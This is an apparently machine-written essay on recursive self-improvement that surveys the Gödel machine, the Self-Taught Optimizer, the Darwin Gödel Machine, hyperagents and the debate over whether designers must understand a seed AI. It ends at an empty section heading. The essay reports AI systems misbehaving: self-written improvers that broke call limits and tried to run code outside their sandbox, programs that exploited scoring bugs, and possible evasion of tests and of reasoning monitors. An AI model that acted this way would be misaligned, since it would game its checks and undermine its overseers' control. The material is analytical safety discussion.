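Schmidhuber argues that when a Gödel machine proves a rewrite useful, the proof automatically covers all the later rewrites that follow from it. This is true if the machine can find such a proof, but the Löbian obstacle is a reason to expect it often cannot, at least when the benefit depends on trusting what the successor will prove later. The machine could still approve a successor that just presses the lever, because it can predict what that successor will do, but it would have more trouble approving one that makes unexpected discoveries.

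People deal with this problem by accepting evidence weaker than proof. A mathematician trusts a colleague who reasons in the same way because the colleague's earlier results have held up. A self-improving program could likewise test a new version of itself on some problems.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

This became practical once language models could write useful code. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program called an improver. It was a *scaffold*, the ordinary code around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver prompted the model for several better versions, scored them and returned the best. Since the improver was itself a program, the researchers could also give it its own code to improve. They scored it by averaging the scores of the solutions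 it produced for a set of test problems.

The main test problem used strings of ten zeros and ones. Each string has a label that depends on whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. If the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 7, a string with ones in positions 2 and 7 but not 5 has an even count. A program has to work out the hidden positions from examples, some of which are labeled wrongly, and then label new strings. There are only 1,024 possible sets of positions, so a good program can try them all, but it has to do so within a short time limit.

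With GPT-4 as the language model, average performance on new examples rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same initial improver got worse on average. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5's ideas were often sensible, but its code was too simple or wrong. One idea, replacing random pieces of text in a program, did little harm to short solutions but damaged the longer improver, which then had to carry out the next round.

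The result is more surprising because the improver initially did better with GPT-3.5, scoring 65% before any self-improvement, compared with 61% with GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues think GPT-4 scored lower mainly because it wrote more complicated solutions, which ran out of time. The GPT-3.5 version started ahead but got worse, so a system's present performance can be a bad guide to its capacity to improve.

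A threshold for self-improvement would also explain the contrast between the models, although three models on one task are too few to show where it lies. The contrast supports Yudkowsky's view that a seed has to understand its own code well enough to choose useful changes, though no proof was needed here.

The gains extended beyond the original task. Zelikman and colleagues took an improver that had gone through four rounds on the string problem and tested it on five other problems. On one of them, finding settings that satisfy a list of logical conditions, solutions from the original improver scored 21.2% and those from the new one scored 75.1%. The smallest gain was from 20.6% to 22.1%. This is good evidence that the program had become a better improver in general, though the new problems were also short programming tasks with automatic scores.

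GPT-4 also proposed keeping several of the best attempts and building on each, a strategy similar to one published after its training data ended. Zelikman and colleagues still did not think its scaffolds were better than those of human experts. They also did not call the process full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Self-Taught Optimizer kept only one improver at a time, so a bad change could spoil everything that followed. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier versions that it can go back to. Its seed was a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent had one tool for running commands and another that could view or replace only whole files. On each iteration, the system did the following:

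1. It chose a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, read the records of a task that the parent had failed and suggested one general improvement.
3. The parent edited a copy of its own code to make this improvement.
4. The new agent attempted 10 coding tasks, and agents that did well went on to more.
5. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

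The choice of parent was random but favored agents with high scores and few working offspring. Each agent's chance was proportional to

1/(1 + e<sup>−10(*s* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *s* is its score as a fraction and *n* is the number of its offspring that can edit code. An agent that scores 50% and has no offspring is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that scores 20%. After it has had four working offspring, it is only about twice as likely. The system therefore tried good agents first but never abandoned the others.

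Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all of Polyglot. The agents had learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a short piece of text without rewriting the rest. They also made several attempts at a problem and used a model to choose the best.

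Some of these improvements would have been hard to choose in advance. Li, Li and Li (2026) point out in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* that two agents both tried to add more precise editing, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%. The scores differed because of the details of the code. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent also scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

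The researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified (sample) | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-improvement: the seed agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

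These results show that the archive was essential, because there was almost no progress without it. They are weaker evidence for recursion. When the seed agent made all the changes, so that no agent could benefit from its own improvements as an editor, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting each agent modify itself added another 11. On Polyglot, the two gains were 14 and 10 points. More than half of the total gain on each benchmark therefore came from repeated trial and selection with a fixed editor.

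Even the extra 11 points may partly reflect higher spending. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version without self-improvement cost about $10,000. But there is more direct evidence that the agents became better at modifying themselves. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the seed agent made every change.

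SWE-bench Verified later turned out to have serious flaws. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released this version of the benchmark, published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems. It chose problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Zhang and colleagues had already suspected that SWE-bench was in the models' training data. The model that suggested improvements could also see the hidden tests for the failed task, although the researchers checked the agents' code and found no sign of copied answers.

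These flaws make the 50% figure unreliable as a measure of programming ability. They do not easily explain the rise from 20%, because the seed and its best descendant used the same language model and faced the same tests. An agent might have become better at getting remembered solutions out of the model, but this is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the seed's score, although it had never practiced on those problems. The best Polyglot agent gained much less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

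### The frozen model

The seed agent's code was short, performed badly and was easy to understand. But it contained a *frozen model*, a trained language model whose weights stay fixed while the code around it changes. Before the experiment began, the model had learned from a huge amount of human writing, including computer code. The seed was therefore like an experienced programmer with a bad text editor, who would work much better with a good editor but wouldn't become more intelligent.

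Zhang and colleagues did an experiment that helps to separate the two. They put other language models into the seed's scaffold and into the best scaffold from each run:

| Benchmark | Language model | Seed scaffold | Best evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (sample) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (sample) | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
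| SWE-bench Verified (sample) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot (all tasks) | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot (all tasks) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot (all tasks) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the scaffold mattered a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than the older Claude in the seed's scaffold but much better in the evolved one, so the seed's scaffold had limited its performance. On Polyglot, the model mattered more. Putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the unmodified seed raised the score to 32.0%, which is higher than o3-mini reached after 80 iterations of self-modification. The evolved scaffold then added only about one point.

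Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the code changes in the Polyglot run, while o3-mini was the model tested. One possible explanation is that the evolved scaffold helped o3-mini do things Claude could already do without it. If so, part of the apparent self-improvement was a stronger model helping a weaker one.

The frozen model probably also limits how far the agent can improve itself. OpenHands, a human-designed scaffold, scored 51.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same SWE-bench tasks, about the same as the evolved agent. The similar scores don't prove that such a limit exists, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have improved the agent further. They also suggest that future agents could rewrite the code that trains the model, which they didn't try because training is so expensive.

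These systems need to understand only part of themselves. A language model can read its scaffold, which is ordinary code, and often predict what a change would do. Neither the model nor anyone else can read its weights in this way, so these systems change only the scaffold, even though the weights do most of the reasoning.

### Systems that change how they look for improvements

The Darwin Gödel Machine also suggested improvements using a fixed procedure that its designers had written specifically for coding agents. An agent that got better at coding also got better at editing itself, but getting better at poetry, for example, would not have helped. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that suggests and makes changes into a single program, called a *hyperagent*, that can edit both parts.

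The hyperagents were also tested on two tasks other than coding. In one, the program read AI research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In the other, it wrote the reward signals used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Over 100 iterations, the median test score rose from 0 to 0.710 on the papers and from 0.060 to 0.372 on the robot. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of 0 on both tasks. After people rewrote its suggestion procedure by hand for these tasks, it reached 0.590 and 0.348. The hyperagents' lead over this version was not statistically significant.

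The hyperagents also made changes that could help with any task. They wrote code to track which versions had scored best, and kept notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, they recorded that a change meant to make the program less harsh had gone too far and made it accept 94% of papers.

To test whether this had made them better at making improvements, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from these runs to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They froze the part that makes changes and gave it 50 iterations to improve the part that does the grading. The original improver gained nothing in the median run, while the experienced ones raised the score from 0 to 0.630. Moving only the part that makes changes gave a gain of 0.620, and moving only the part that does the task gave 0.100.

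This is the best evidence so far that a program of this kind can learn to improve programs and use that skill on a different problem. But the size of the gain is misleading, because the initial grader scored 0 for giving answers in the wrong format. Much of the rise may come from fixing the format and letting the frozen model use ability it already had. The advantage of experience also shrank over time. After 200 iterations in which everything could change, experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

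*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related systems. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform. This addresses the problem seen with GPT-3.5, whose good initial score did little to predict later results.

Li and colleagues compare such systems by four conditions. People must be able to inspect and modify the system, an AI must propose the changes, feedback must select among them, and the selected versions must be able to produce further versions. Of the systems they compare, only the Darwin Gödel Machine fully meets all four. Their study is a useful classification, but it ran no new experiments and so does not confirm the earlier results independently. It also emphasizes how much people provided, including the seed, the tests and the rules for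 keeping new versions. The main systems differ as follows:

| System | What it could change | What people chose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software | Initial code, axioms and utility function | No practical success in its original form |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver's code | Language model, problems and scoring | Gains over three rounds with GPT-4, losses with weaker models |
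| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools and ways of working | Language models, benchmarks, archive rules and suggestion procedure | About level with a human-designed scaffold after 80 iterations |
| Hyperagents | Tools, ways of working and suggestion procedure | Language models, tests and, in the main runs, the choice of parents | 0.61 to 0.64 on mathematics grading after 200 iterations, with or without earlier experience |

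### The evaluator as a limit

A system that improves by trial may exploit any mistake in its evaluator. In an early version of the string problem, Zelikman and colleagues calculated accuracy with a formula that assumed the answers would be arranged in a certain way. One program returned them in a different arrangement and received an accuracy of over 1,000% without becoming any better at the task.

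Rules that the evaluator doesn't enforce tend to disappear. The researchers had limited how often a program could call the language model, and at first most programs stayed within the limit. But those that exceeded it did better, so the improver selected them. In another test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 new improvers, and 0.42% of them tried to run code outside the sandbox meant to contain it. A warning in the code didn't reduce this. The rate was lower, at 0.12%, for GPT-3.5, which was worse at self-improvement.

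Even a correct evaluator may miss small improvements, for the same reason that comparing two similar chess programs takes tens of thousands of games. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench tests cost about $350 for 60 tasks. To detect a rise in an agent's success rate from 50% to 51%, each version would need its own random set of about 19,000 tasks, costing over $110,000. Testing both versions on the same tasks would reduce the number needed, but the system usually judged agents on 60 tasks or fewer. It could find large improvements, but would often miss small ones or keep changes that scored well by luck. Progress could therefore stall while many small improvements remained.

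Many valuable abilities also have no clear test. For the research papers, the evaluator compared the hyperagents' predictions with conferences' actual decisions, but reviewers at such conferences often disagree. A program that predicted every decision correctly would reproduce the reviewers' mistakes, and this evaluator could not reward a program for judging papers better than the reviewers had.

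The easiest way for a system to get a higher score is often to make the test easier, so letting it improve its own evaluator may not solve these problems. The hyperagents could not change how the researchers evaluated them, partly for this kind of safety reason. The Gödel machine has a more elegant protection, since it can replace its utility function only if doing so would be better according to the current one. But someone still has to write the original utility function as a formula.

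## Must the designers understand the early stages?

The programmers of the Darwin Gödel Machine could read every line of its seed's code, but not the weights of the language model inside it. People have long disagreed about whether a more ambitious seed would require deeper understanding. Some think nobody can build an intelligent machine, even a weak one, without first knowing how intelligence works. Others worry more about predicting what a seed will become than about building it, since prediction may be impossible even for people who fully understand the first version.

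### Building without understanding

The argument that understanding must come first is short:

1. People can design only what they understand.
2. Nobody understands general intelligence.
3. Therefore nobody can design a generally intelligent machine, or a seed that would grow into one.

The physicist David Deutsch defended a version of the view that designers must understand the early stages, in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He had no doubt that a machine with general intelligence is possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything that a brain does. But he thought nobody was close to knowing how brains achieve their unique abilities, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming a general intelligence than Turing would have been. Deutsch considered the essential ability to be creating new explanations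 by making guesses and criticizing them. He argued that until philosophers understand this better, programmers will not know what their program is supposed to do.

According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen thought the necessary software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. He thought people were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045. The writer Lincoln Cannon replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Copying a brain requires less understanding than designing one, but someone would still have to know which details to copy. The copy would also be as hard to understand as the original, so copying would not produce an understandable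 seed.

The first premise is false if "design" includes every way of producing something on purpose. People bred wheat from wild grasses thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Evolution produced human brains without any understanding. Yudkowsky calls it the extreme case of design-and-test, "where intelligence equals zero". Objecting that evolution needed billions of years and is not a designer changes the argument. Understanding would then be a way to save time, and the question would be whether a faster process can also work without it.

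Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, can find the right weights without the programmer needing to know them. It measures how wrong a network's answers are, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, and the correct answer for an input of 2 is 6, so the right weight is 3. If the weight starts at 1 and each step removes 40% of its distance from 3, it goes to 1.8, then 2.28, and reaches 2.99 after ten steps.

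Anyone can see what a network with one weight has learned. Researchers have also worked out in detail how some small networks do simple tasks, but not how a large language model, with its billions of weights, does most of what it can do.

Building a language model may soon take even less understanding. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch with the computing resources it had, giving it no details about how to proceed. The AI trained a small model, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several kinds, apparently with some success. The same request would have worked for someone who did not know what a neural network was, though this was one informal trial and the new model was far weaker than the AI that built it.

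The second premise is harder to judge because people disagree about what counts as general intelligence. Conitzer writes that it is now very hard to find concrete tasks that AI researchers are confident AI won't be able to do anytime soon. If the best current systems have even a crude form of general intelligence, then people have built it without understanding it, and the argument fails.

David Deutsch would probably deny that the designers understand the early stages. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that nobody can test for general intelligence as they would test a piece of software, because human thinking is mainly a matter of choosing one's motivations. This may be a fair account of what makes people special, but it makes his argument less relevant to seed programs. A program that outperformed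 every human at AI research could start an intelligence explosion whether or not it had chosen to do research.

The weaker claim, that designers must understand something, still holds. They need a process that produces changes, a way to tell which changes are better, and some reason to expect that small improvements can lead to large ones. The designers of a learning program need to know much more about learning than about what the program will learn.

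### Deep design or simple methods

When he wrote about seed AI in 2002, Yudkowsky wanted designers to understand far more than this. He recommended "usefully deep designs" and told researchers to assume that the problem of AI is always harder and deeper than it looks.

Yudkowsky explained what a shallow design misses by imagining researchers who want a computer to add but do not know how addition works. They might enter facts one by one, such as 21 + 16 = 37. They would need about 18 billion billion facts to cover every pair of 32-bit numbers, while a short routine that adds digits and carries would do the same. He thought many AI researchers had made this mistake about concepts. They gave a program a symbol for "light bulb" and linked it to other symbols, but left out the layers of perception and imagery that give the concept its content in a human mind.

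He also tried to picture a triangular light bulb. In less than a second, he saw a pyramid with smooth edges. His mind had turned a flat shape into a solid one, noticed that sharp glass is dangerous, and rounded the edges, but he could not observe how it did any of this. He concluded that people cannot see most of the machinery of their own thought, and that designers would have to work out what it does and build something equivalent. Neural networks could learn many kinds of problem, he wrote, but "genericity is not the same as generality," and he did not expect general-purpose learning methods to replace this design work.

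Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history of AI. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods that make use of large amounts of computation have always won in the end over methods based on human knowledge. He gives four examples:

- In chess, many researchers had tried to write programs that understood the game as people do. They were dismayed in 1997 when a program based on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov.
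- In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge. About twenty years after the chess result, programs that combined search with learning did much better.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, starting with a competition in the 1970s.
- In computer vision, researchers once told programs to look for edges and simple shapes. Neural networks with very few built-in assumptions perform much better.

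Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computation. If the cost halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after a decade. Built-in knowledge brings real progress at first, but the progress levels off because the knowledge gains little from more computation and often complicates a program in ways that make the computation harder to use. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep improving as computation grows.

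Yudkowsky and Sutton agree that the contents of a mind are enormously complex, and both distrust people's impressions of how they think. But Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to design much of that complexity, while Sutton wants them to build in only methods a program can use to discover it.

The record since 2002 mostly supports Sutton. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than programs that had learned from human games. Language models acquired a wide range of abilities through training, without anyone having to write a theory of concepts, and no deliberately designed mind of the kind Yudkowsky described has come close to them. Conitzer recalls that before the rise of deep learning, AI methods usually worked less well than researchers had hoped, but some recent ones have worked much better than anyone expected. Yudkowsky's warning against simple methods was reasonable in 2002, given how often they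 had disappointed people, but it was a poor guide to what would succeed.

The record is less clear about how little knowledge people need to supply. Language models learn from text, so they begin with much of what people have already discovered. Sutton wants programs "that can discover like we can", and a model trained on millions of human explanations is at best a partial example. Even his own example of computer vision includes some human design. The networks he mentions use *convolution*, which applies the same small pattern detector everywhere in an image. Somebody first had to notice that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image.

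Sutton's examples also have good evaluators. A program wins a game or loses it, and people can check whether it has identified a word or an object correctly. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation and general methods keep winning but asks for which problems this is true. There is no comparable test, for example, of whether someone has chosen a good research question. The scientist Michael Nielsen objects to Sutton's word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. The lesson doesn't settle how much knowledge a team building a seed now should put into it, given the computers the team can afford.

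There is also a difference between becoming capable and becoming good at redesigning oneself. Yudkowsky wanted a deep design partly so that the AI could understand it. He described four stages in an AI's understanding of its own code:

1. It can rewrite code to run faster without changing the method that the code follows.
2. It can replace one method with another because it knows what each is for.
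3. It can connect a measure of usefulness with particular methods, and so invent and test new ones.
4. It understands how all its parts together produce intelligence, and can add a new part that contributes to intelligence in a new way.

In 2002 he thought even the second stage was beyond existing AI. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine roughly reached the third stage, but only for their scaffolds. A system might improve its training method by trial and error without reaching the fourth. Simple methods have proved better for building capable systems, but nobody knows whether a system built this way can keep improving itself without understanding itself better.

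### The saying about simple brains

According to a well-known saying, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. LINGUIST List traces the saying to *The Biological Origin of Human Values*, a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credits his father, Emerson Pugh, with using it around 1938. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* notes that a slightly different version is often attributed to somebody else.

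The saying is partly true if "understand" means to hold every detail in one's head, because a brain cannot contain a complete record of itself and still have room for anything else. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Someone who read a description of one connection every second would need about three million years to finish.

Understanding a system rarely requires knowing the details of every part, and even a system with many parts may have a short explanation. A doctor can understand how a heart pumps blood without knowing the position of every muscle cell, because the same few principles apply to all of them. Some of the brain's complexity may also come from many repetitions of a few kinds of circuit, though nobody knows how much.

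People also do not have to understand a system alone. No engineer knows every part of an airliner. One team understands the engines and another the flight software, and they write down what the others need to know. If a million people shared the reading of those 100 trillion connections, they would finish in a little over three years. They would still have to understand what they had read, and somebody would have to see how the parts fit together. But the size of one brain sets no obvious limit on what a community with written records and computers can understand.

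The saying is even less relevant to a seed, which may be much simpler than its designers' brains. In an article from the Allen Institute, the neuroscientist Stephen Smith doubts that a simple, easily understood machine could explain all of human feeling, history, art and science. He may be right about the adult brain, but the instructions from which a complex system grows can be much simpler than the system, so people may be able to understand the instructions even if they can't understand the system.

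A system can be simple and still not be fully understood. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, but they still cannot predict everything the worm will do.

### Why reading the code is not enough

Designers who understand every line of a seed may still be unable to work out from the code what it will eventually do. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 that limits such predictions. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever prints a certain word. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

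A short program can be hard to predict. Ten lines of code can go through the even numbers above two and print "stop" on finding one that is not the sum of two primes. A programmer can understand this code in a minute, but nobody knows whether it will ever print anything, because that depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742.

Someone may settle Goldbach's conjecture one day, so this example shows only that prediction can be difficult. To see why no general method can exist, suppose that somebody claims to have written a checker that can always tell whether a program will print "stop". A programmer can defeat it as follows:

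1. Write a new program that contains the checker and a way to reproduce its own code.
2. Have the new program run the checker on that code.
3. If the checker predicts that the program will print "stop", the program ends without printing anything.
4. If the checker predicts that it will not, the program prints "stop".

The checker is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write a checker that is always right. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

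The theorem rules out a method that works for *every* program, but people often prove things about particular programs, especially programs written with a proof in mind. Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to real computers, which have limited memory and so must eventually stop or repeat. This makes little practical difference, since a memory of only 300 bits has more than 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, far too many to check.

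A bigger problem for a seed that learns is that much of its later behavior comes from data rather than code. The same training code can produce a model that writes French or one that writes chess moves, depending on its training data. To predict what the seed will do, designers who understood the code perfectly would also have to know all the data it will encounter and how it will change itself in response.

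### Predicting a smarter agent

Vernor Vinge, who popularized the idea of a technological singularity, pointed out that people cannot predict the particular choices of an agent more intelligent than they are. This limit would remain even if they knew the code and the data. As a science fiction writer, Vinge had found it impossible to write convincingly about a character much smarter than himself, because he would have had to think of what the character would do.

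If a beginner could predict every move a chess grandmaster would make, the beginner could play those moves and be just as strong. So a much weaker player can't predict all of the grandmaster's moves, but can still predict with great confidence that the grandmaster will win. More generally, an agent's steps become harder to predict as it becomes more skilled, though its success may become easier to predict.

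Cortese (2014) goes further than Vinge's point allows when he claims, in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, that unpredictability is essential to superintelligence, and that it is contradictory to want both a superintelligent machine and an accurate advance understanding of what it will produce. This is true of the machine's new ideas, since anyone who could predict an idea in full would already have had it, but not of everything about the machine. Few people can predict the product of two ten-digit numbers at a glance, but they can know that a good calculator will get it right, and that if the numbers end in 7 and 3, the product will end in 1.

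Cortese proposes that a seed should never get far ahead of people. It would have to find a way to raise human intelligence to each new level before raising its own, and a test would confirm that the two were equal. People might then be able to understand each new version as it arrived. But the seed itself would design both the changes to human brains and the test, so people would have to trust its work before they were intelligent enough to check it. The plan also assumes that brains are about as easy to improve as software, although Cortese gives reasons to think they are much harder.

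### What designers can check

Designers often do not need to predict every step, because they can check the properties they care about. Factoring a large number may be extremely difficult, but anyone with a calculator can check a program's answer by multiplying the factors, without knowing how the program found them.

They can also limit an AI's actions in ways that do not depend on its reasoning. Suppose every payment an AI makes has to pass through a short program that rejects any payment over $100 and allows at most ten payments a day. If this program works and the AI has no other way to spend money, it cannot spend more than $1,000 a day, however intelligent it is. The designers can prove this from a few lines of code without understanding the AI.

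The Gödel machine applies the same principle to self-improvement. It must prove that a rewrite is useful, but it doesn't have to predict everything the new version will do. The Löbian obstacle makes such proofs hard to find when they depend on trusting the new version's reasoning.

All these methods require a precise description of what to check. "Spends no more than $1,000 a day" is precise, but an AI could do a lot of harm without spending anything. "Does nothing its designers would regret" is too vague to check. The assumption that the AI has no other way to spend money might also be false. An intelligent system may get around a limit in a way its designers did not think of, or persuade a person to make the payment. A few of the programs that GPT-4 wrote in the Self-Taught Optimizer experiment tried to get around a similar limit, the sandbox.

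When designers cannot state a property precisely, they can test for it. If a system passes 1,000 tests chosen at random, they can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of similar cases. That may be good enough for a program that makes ten decisions a day, but a program that makes a million could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. The result also applies only to the version they tested, in situations like those in the tests. A self-improving system keeps changing, and its increasing abilities take it into new situations. The system may also behave differently during tests. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. An AI could learn to do something similar if it could tell when people were testing it.

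Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers cannot read a model's weights, but they can search this text for signs that the model is planning to cheat or evade a restriction. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. This suggests that developers cannot count on such text staying readable as models improve, though it does not mean that the model was hiding anything. Conitzer cites a story by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which an AI's thoughts change in content as well as wording, much as scientific language differs from everyday talk, and safeguards that look for bad thoughts no longer recognize them.

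### Is it safe to start?

In a paper dated November 2026, Conitzer asks whether people should set recursive self-improvement in motion at all. At an October event held by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, his working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. The members were skeptical from the start but came up with many conditions. Some were fairly concrete, such as making computer systems harder to attack. Another was a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One condition, which Conitzer does not think was a joke, was to make sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

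He believes that the conditions varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. The process might fizzle out, but if it did not, he thinks they had one of these results in mind:

- AI becomes a much more powerful version of what exists now. It hacks systems and proves theorems with ease, but affects the physical world only through the connections that already exist.
- AI acts directly in the physical world, for example by running and building robot factories, but still reasons in terms that people can understand.
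- AI comes to think about the world in ways that people cannot follow at all.

If people could no longer follow the AI's thinking, it might be unable to get a useful opinion from them even if it wanted one. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can show whether it would like dinner or a walk, but it has no idea what the move involves, and will understand little of what happened even afterwards.

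Some people reply that human intelligence is universal, so people can eventually understand anything, however slowly, but Conitzer is not sure. Physicists can predict the results of quantum experiments, but he suspects that quantum physics may already be at the limit of human intuition, and intuition may be necessary to see what a theory makes possible. An alien with no feeling for ordinary mechanics might calculate the result of every experiment correctly and still never think of the wheel. The worry is plausible, but the example is imaginary, and engineers have used quantum theory to invent lasers and transistors.

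The different outcomes call for different precautions. Better computer security would help against an AI that stays within today's networks, but would do little about one that people could not understand. Conitzer does not know how anyone could show in advance which outcome to expect, and he doubts that many people have thought about it carefully. He would want more clarity about this before anyone started.

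Many people at AI companies hope to make AI safe by having AI do the safety research. Conitzer thinks it makes sense to get help from AI, but calls *fully* automating this research a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI and leave all further safety work to it, building that AI was the last safety work they did, whether or not they got it right. He doubts that they could do this well without knowing what might go wrong, and points out that leading models have recently failed in ways he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated.

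People might start the process anyway if they expected somebody else to. Conitzer analyzes this as a game between two players, such as companies or countries. A player who starts recursive self-improvement gains 1 unit of benefit, and each process does expected damage *r* to both players. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If only one does, that player gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If neither starts, both get 0.

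With *r* at 3/4, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each loses half a unit and would have been better off if neither had started. With *r* at 3/2, neither player has a reason to start, because a player who starts loses more than they gain by it.

The damage may not add up in this way, however. If self-improving AI is certain either to destroy everything or to destroy nothing, a second process adds no risk. Both players then get 1 − *r* when both start. With *r* at 3/2, neither has a reason to start if the other holds back, but if one starts, the other might as well do the same. Conitzer compares them to two neighbors in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but once one of them does, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. His payoffs have the following results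 for other values of *r*:

| Damage from one process (*r*) | If the damage adds up | If a second process adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/2 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both start, and both lose | Both start, and both gain |
| More than 1 | Neither starts | Either neither starts, or both start and both lose |

The model is very simple. It treats starting as a single decision, although companies already use AI to speed up AI research and could slide gradually into full automation. It also assumes that both players have the same *r* and know it, whereas players who disagreed about *r* might make opposite choices that each found sensible. The table shows how much the results depend on *r* and on whether the damage adds up. Conitzer thinks the truth about the damage is probably somewhere between the two cases, and he warns that the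 story of the house makes the risks sound better understood than they are.

### How far an understandable start goes

An understandable seed has advantages. Its designers can look for mistakes before they run it, and they know which parts it can change and how it decides whether a change is an improvement. They can set limits on it that are simple enough to verify. If it fails early, they have a good chance of finding out why.

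The designers might keep some of these advantages for longer by reviewing every change. Suppose each new version changes 200 lines of code and a careful programmer can review 200 lines an hour. One programmer could easily keep up with one new version a day, but a thousand a day would require 125 programmers working eight hours each, and even they might miss a problem caused by several individually harmless changes. Programmers could not review changes to a neural network's weights this way.

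The reviewers might also stop making real decisions. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding whether to release a defendant on bail, who learns that an AI has classified the defendant as high-risk. He doubts that the judge would often go against the AI. A programmer would find it even harder to reject a change that a far more capable system has recommended with persuasive arguments.

Early understanding could have its most lasting effect on the seed's goals, because a self-improving system will normally judge later changes by the goals it already has. Suppose its designers want it to cure diseases but tell it to maximize its score on a medical test. A later version may understand what they meant, but it will have no reason to correct the mistake if doing so would lower its score. Designers who can read the seed's code are more likely to notice such a mistake before they start. But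 they can understand exactly how the code works and still not realize that maximizing the score is the wrong goal.

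## How far apart a dull mind and a brilliant one are as designs

Suppose a team has built a machine about as intelligent as a dull human. Making it a genius might take only a few small adjustments, or it might take a completely different design. Which of these is true affects how much a seed would have to change about itself, and how much time people would have between the first machine that can do an ordinary job and the first that is better at science than they are.

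### The village idiot and Einstein

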